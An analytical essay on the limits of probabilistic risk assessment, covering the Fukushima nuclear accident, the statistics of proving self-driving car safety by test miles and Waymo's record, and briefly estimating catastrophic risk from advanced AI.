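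The reply is weaker than it seems, because the result depends on which evidence the analyst uses. The civil engineers treated tsunami records from before 1896 as less reliable and allowed analysts to drop doubtful ones. They also concentrated on evidence from near each site. At Fukushima Daiichi, builders had lowered the ground by 25 metres to reach bedrock, which removed any old tsunami deposits. An analyst who left out the older evidence would have put a much lower rate into the same formula and got a reassuring answer. In the village of Fudai, the mayor used local records rather than a formula when he fought for a seawall of 15.5 metres instead of the planned 10, and Epstein judged that it protected people better than the other walls he described.

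PRA analysts could also have omitted the danger. Epstein looked at the PRAs for two Californian plants, Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, and found that neither included a tsunami exceeding the plant's defences. A similar study at Fukushima would have taken the 5.7-metre limit for granted. Another analyst told him that PRAs generally ignored the chance that one event would damage several reactors on the same site, as happened at Fukushima.

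A Japanese national table dated January 2011 gave Fukushima Daiichi a 0.0% chance of an earthquake of intensity 6 or more within thirty years, on a scale that stops at 7. The Hamaoka plant, southwest of Tokyo, had an 84% chance. Shaking of about that intensity hit Fukushima ten weeks later. Epstein assumes that the zero was a rounded figure below 0.05% and complains that it reinforced the belief that there was no danger. He also quotes the seismologist Robert Geller, who pointed out that since 1979 the earthquakes that killed ten or more people in Japan had struck places with relatively low official probabilities. One miss could be bad luck, but this pattern is the best support for Squair in the Fukushima case, even though the tsunami, rather than the shaking, seems to have done most of the damage.

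Epstein agrees with Squair's premise, writing that probability "measures a state of knowledge or belief", but he concludes from Fukushima that PRAs should be improved. He wants analysts to publish the whole range of their uncertainty, not just the average, and to reconsider what they habitually leave out, such as waves that overtop the seawall and damage to several reactors at once. TEPCO has since moved in this direction. Souma, Imai and colleagues describe a PRA model that the company developed using lessons from the accident.

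### Downer's four defences

Downer doubts that repairs like these can restore the authority of the numbers. He thinks the accident should have lowered confidence in nuclear risk calculations everywhere, but people kept their confidence by treating it as an exception. He sorts their arguments into four defences.

The *interpretive* defence is that the assessment did not fail, because the tsunami was larger than anything the designers had to allow for. The American Nuclear Society even suggested that the outcome could count as a "success" given the scale of the disaster. Downer answers that deciding which conditions a plant has to survive is part of assessing it. I find this convincing, because an analysis that is correct only for waves up to 5.7 metres is not much use to people facing a 13-metre one.

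The *relevance* defence is that Fukushima, as an old Japanese plant, has little bearing on others. Downer points out that its reactors were an American design still in use at 23 US plants, and that regulators had repeatedly reviewed the design with updated methods and declared it safe. He also recalls that three years before the Chernobyl accident, a senior official at the International Atomic Energy Agency called a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island "practically impossible" in Chernobyl's type of reactor. The Carnegie report contains evidence for and against the defence. Chinshan and the French upgrades show that some plants were better protected against flooding. But the French regulator found that none of the country's operating reactors had a backup way to remove heat if the main one failed, and some European experts thought the Fukushima reactors probably met the American rules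 for surviving a blackout.

Downer's third target is the *compliance* defence, exemplified by the Carnegie report, that the calculations would have been sound if people had followed the rules. He answers that people always break some rules and that rules never cover every situation, so an assessment that assumes perfect behaviour leaves out a cause of accidents. The report's own figures show how much this matters. Acton and Hibbs count one major release of radiation for about every 7,500 years of reactor operation. An international safety group expects fifteen times fewer, about one in 110,000 years, if operators follow best practice. People living near a plant need to know the probability given how operators actually behave. Acton and Hibbs can still be right that the accident was preventable, because each mistake can be avoidable even if mistakes are common across hundreds of reactors.

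The *redemption* defence is that experts have found the errors and fixed them. Downer accepts that assessments improve after accidents but argues that nobody can tell how many errors remain, and the next surprise may have nothing to do with tsunamis. Epstein's proposals are open to this objection because the accident had already exposed the omissions he names.

The world's accident record makes it hard to believe that the calculations were right and Japan was unlucky, though Downer admits in a footnote that this is possible. The Carnegie figures imply about 15,000 years of reactor operation and three severe accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At a rate of one accident in 100,000 years, the expected number is 0.15, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 2,000. Even without Chernobyl, which Western experts often left out, the chance of two or more is only about 1%.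 A month after Fukushima, Ramana (2011) wrote in *Beyond our imagination* that severe accidents had been much more frequent than risk models predicted. The record shows that the industry's general figure was too optimistic, but because it lumps together old and new designs, it cannot show that the estimate for any particular modern reactor is wrong.

Downer's own argument also depends on probabilities. To show that the next disaster might come from elsewhere, he cites a claim that a dam failure upstream of an American nuclear plant such as Oconee, in South Carolina, is hundreds of times more probable than the Japanese tsunami. If the tsunami was a once-in-1,000-years event, that would mean a dam failure at least once every five years on average, which can't be right. He still needs some such comparison, because a regulator with a limited budget has to decide whether to deal with the dam or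 the seawall first, and a rough probability that others can check is better than none.

Squair's stronger claim is that governments should treat risk assessments as judgements open to challenge, and plan for meltdowns even when the calculated chance is tiny. He allows that assessors might eventually learn from their failures to make adequate estimates, as aviation did over billions of flights and thousands of accidents. But the public would not tolerate anywhere near that many meltdowns.

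## Self-driving cars and AI as systems without a track record

Self-driving cars gather experience much faster than nuclear reactors do, so it should be easier to check claims about their safety by counting accidents. In April 2016, members of the System Safety list discussed how much experience would be enough. Although Squair is wary of claims about rare disasters, he wrote on 18 April in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Squair, 2016) that he would "personally be comfortable after a couple of months of realistic road trials".

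The thread had opened four days earlier with a link to *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock from the US research organisation RAND. They calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

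Squair gave hardly any reasons for his view. He said he was "making a bunch of assumptions" but did not list them. When Ladkin joked that the list's members would have to volunteer, Squair replied that the issue was more that he did not see the value others might see in "multi million trip test programs".

### The arithmetic of test miles

RAND's simplest calculation assumes that the test cars kill nobody. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance *p* of a death, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). To claim 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the testers need so many clean miles that a car with rate *p* would have had only a 5% chance of completing them:

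e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3.0, and n ≈ 3.0 / p

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) notes that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is a minimum, which rises to about 435 million miles if one person dies during the test and about 578 million if two do. A car as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of passing the original test, and a car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance.

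Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If the cars' death rate is 20% below the human one, the testers need about 5 billion miles to rule out chance as a plausible explanation. Over that distance, human drivers would kill about 54 people and the test cars about 43. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the RAND study, gives the distance as 500 billion miles and the time as 225 years. Strigini's fleet would cover only about 5 billion miles in that time, so the 500 billion looks like a slip.

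The formula also holds only if the software stays the same. Martyn Thomas, another member of the list, asked how anyone would recertify the cars after a change. Mike Ellims, an engineer who knew the car industry well, thought that Google's approach was to rerun all its past driving in simulation. This can catch a new version's failures in situations the cars have already met, but not in new ones. In a later thread, Les Chambers said that every update invalidates the safety claims for the previous version. One of his engineers had nearly destroyed a $10 million chemical reactor with one wrong configuration setting.

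The test roads have to be representative too. Bertrand Ricque, who worked for a French defence company, gave an example in the same thread of a fault that no mileage would reveal. A programmer remembers that every fourth year is a leap year but forgets that most century years are exceptions. The software will work correctly from 2001 to 2099 and then get the date wrong in 2100.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

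Squair was responding to a proposed target much smaller than 275 million miles. Bishop (2016), the chief scientist of the safety consultancy Adelard, had suggested that testers count crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from killing people. Using RAND's graph, he estimated that about a million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas added that the cars would need to face the same conditions as human drivers, equally often.

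Bishop's figure is about right. RAND's benchmarks for human drivers are 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or an estimated 382 including unreported ones. Dividing 3.0 by these rates gives 1.6 million and 0.8 million crash-free miles.

The weak step in the argument is inferring deaths from crashes, which works only if driverless cars have roughly the same mixture of minor and deadly crashes as human drivers, and they may not. In the thread *a public beta phase*, Ellims described the first fatal crash of a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The car's radar apparently classified the side of a truck as a road sign. The car lost its roof and continued down the road, apparently without detecting that it had crashed. A human driver might have more minor crashes, but would be unlikely to drive on without noticing a crash like this one.

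Squair did not say how many cars the trial would involve. At Bishop's pace, a hundred cars would cover about 167,000 miles in two months. If they crashed ten times as often as human drivers, they would have a 96% chance of at least one reportable crash over that distance, so a short trial is a good way to detect very bad driving. But if they had a flaw that killed someone every 10 million miles, roughly nine times the human death rate, they would have a 98% chance of completing the trial without killing anyone.

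If the hundred cars drove day and night, they would cover about 3.6 million miles in two months, which is more than Bishop's test requires. Even if nobody died, that would show only that the death rate was less than about 76 times the human rate. "A couple of months" is therefore a defensible length for a test of crashes but far too short for a test of deaths.

### What the driverless fleets have shown since

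When the list had this discussion, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009, according to Ellims (2016). Google's project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

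These percentages imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The serious crashes are much rarer. Waymo's safety data to March 2026, covering about 220 million miles, show 47 fewer than expected from human drivers, a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of fifty. An estimate based on three crashes is imprecise, but if the human benchmark is fair, the true rate is still very probably at least 80% lower than the human rate.

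Deaths are harder to judge. Waymo (2026) combines serious and fatal injuries in its headline figure. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected over 270 million miles, so even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of RAND's minimum. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes rural roads and motorways across the country.

The fleet drove about 50 million miles between March and June. At that pace, one version of the software would take about sixteen months to reach 275 million miles, so a company that updates its software more often than that never finishes the test for any version. The company can reasonably argue that each version resembles the last, but that argument rests on engineering judgement, not on the mileage.

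The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Quartz (2026) also reports that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results are therefore strong evidence about ordinary crashes on those roads, but much weaker evidence about conditions such as snow on a mountain road.

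Average safety can also improve while some people face more risk. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must do more than reduce total harm. For example, it must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups or drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person. Waymo's record looks good for vulnerable road users, at least, since Quartz reports a 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians.

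Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, not in a test programme before release. Grazebrook (2016), an Airbus engineer, had recommended something similar in a reply to Squair. He pointed out that realistic road tests put the public at as much risk as a gradual, well-monitored release, and suggested that regulators require a "black box" recorder in every car. The next day, Squair proposed a compatible scheme, with a law to encourage the technology, compulsory insurance, caps on liability and central collection of accident data for insurers.

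### What a proof can cover

Mileage gives almost no information about a failure that hits the whole fleet at once. Thousands of cars run the same software, and an attacker who gets into the update system could make them all crash at the same time, so the assumption that each mile is independent fails. If a fleet has a 5% chance each year of such an attack, it has a 60% chance of going ten years without one, whether it drives a million miles in that time or a billion.

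Thomas had asked whether people should simply accept the "huge attack surface" of a fleet of autonomous vehicles. Squair replied on 22 April that this was one more aspect of the Internet of Things, the growing collection of everyday devices with network connections. He wrote that if there was ever a solid economic argument for using formal methods and proofs on an industrial scale, this was it. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows, not just the inputs somebody has tested.

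Ellims took Squair to mean the driving software and asked how anyone could prove that a machine-learning system "had learnt the right response for all possible circumstances". Engineers can prove that a learning algorithm meets its specification, but not that the examples taught it correctly or completely. A proof might show that a neural network multiplies its numbers correctly, but the network could still mistake a truck for a road sign. Ellims expected the learned part to need some kind of statistical approach and admitted that finding one was a major problem. Two years later, a speaker in the Software Freedom Law Center's *Software Governance and Automobiles* said there was no state of the art for verifying anything related to machine learning.

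Squair answered that he was thinking of cars whose software people can access, monitor and modify remotely, not of the learning component. He wrote, admitting to some "hand waving", that many attacks exploit bugs in communication protocols, so it would be logical to prove those protocols correct. This fits his first message, which was a reply to Thomas's point about attacks. The distinction is a good one, because engineers can specify exactly which messages a car should accept but not what a pedestrian looks like.

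Ellims then pointed out that some manufacturers had not properly separated the Bluetooth connection from the car's internal network, so an attacker who took over the entertainment system could send false messages to better-protected parts such as the engine. Proving that each protocol works as specified would not fix this, because the fault is in how the parts connect. Squair replied that a group of security researchers known as LANGSEC was working on this area and wanted to revise Postel's principle, the old internet rule that programs should be strict about what they send and tolerant about what they accept. Stricter programs would reject more malformed messages, but a well-formed message from a hijacked entertainment system could still get through.

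### Squair's comfort and his warnings

Squair is comfortable with short trials, which is hard to reconcile with his view that calculations leave out the hazards nobody has perceived. A two-month trial gives unexpected hazards less time to appear than a long one, so if he doubts that millions of trips would reveal them, he should doubt even more that a short trial would.

On the most charitable reading, he was separating two kinds of danger. Ordinary crashes are frequent, so a short trial can rule out a terrible driver, and insurers can learn the rest from accident data as the fleet grows. Attacks on a whole fleet are rare but could be disastrous, and he asked for proof of safety against them. On this reading, he objected to very long test programmes because they would add little about crashes that insurers would not learn anyway, and almost nothing about fleet-wide attacks. His messages are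 consistent with this argument, but he never makes it in full. He also said only that he himself would be comfortable, and a regulator needs a higher standard than that before exposing millions of people who have not agreed to the risk.

His comments on Tesla that July give the reading some support. Squair distinguished the individual's view of risk from society's, and wrote that technologies of this sort reduce the overall death rate even though no safety system is perfect. People do not ban smoke detectors just because they sometimes fail. But if he meant Autopilot itself, its record was far too short to support the claim. In April Ellims had put Autopilot's total at 47 million miles, a distance over which average human drivers would cause about half a death.

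In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes an objection to this line of argument. A drug company whose trial kills a patient can't excuse itself by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison has some force, although patients in a trial have agreed to take part, unlike pedestrians near a test car.

Squair also criticised Tesla. He wrote that aviation had already shown how profoundly automation changes an operator's job, and that railways had mostly unhappy experience with devices meant to keep drivers alert. The same problem arose in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes Squair, who thought the footage obviously showed that the driver was distracted and recalled that Thomas had predicted this outcome in a lecture. Squair (2018) expected Uber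 to lose in a civil court for devising a method of supervision that "demonstrably doesn't work". Ladkin added that researchers had found that pilots tend to debug the automation rather than take over and fly when an automated aircraft behaves oddly.

The accident weakens the case for being comfortable with "realistic road trials", because these trials rely on a person to catch the car's mistakes. If the person can't do that, the trial is effectively a public release, as Grazebrook had said.

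### Advanced AI

Searches turned up no post in which Squair gives a view on advanced AI, but other people have made arguments like his about it. The 2025 paper *Dark Speculation* deals with harms from AI that nobody can list in advance, and a paper by Marco Grossi from the same year deals with estimates of existential risk from AI (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

RAND's formula helps to show why a track record is even less useful for AI than for cars. Suppose an AI system handles a million requests without a catastrophe. At 95% confidence, the chance of catastrophe per request is below about 3 in a million. If people then send it a billion requests, that limit still allows up to about 3,000 catastrophes. Developers also replace their models often, and the old model's record may not apply to a new one, which may be able to do new kinds of damage. Waymo can estimate its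 rate of serious crashes because it has had a few, but nobody would be left to make the corresponding estimate after an extinction, so any record people can examine will contain no extinctions.

The main reason to estimate the risk anyway is that people still have to decide what to do about it. *Risk and uncertainty* argues that a sharp division between risks and uncertainties can lead people to make decisions in strange and inferior ways. Even if people refuse to give a probability, their decision implies one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. A government that decides by expected loss and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 5,000. Once someone has worked that out, others can ask whether the government really believes it.

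A rough estimate is often enough. If one adviser puts the chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000, the government should buy the safeguard either way. The decision is harder if the second adviser's figure is 1 in 100,000, because at that probability the safeguard is worth only about $50 million. A Bayesian would average the two estimates, weighting each by the chance that it is right. Even if the government gives the first adviser only a 10% chance of being right, the average is about 1 in 1,000, and the safeguard is still worth buying. But as with the chance that an analysis is wrong, the result depends almost entirely on the 10% figure, and the government has no equivalent of test miles to check it against.
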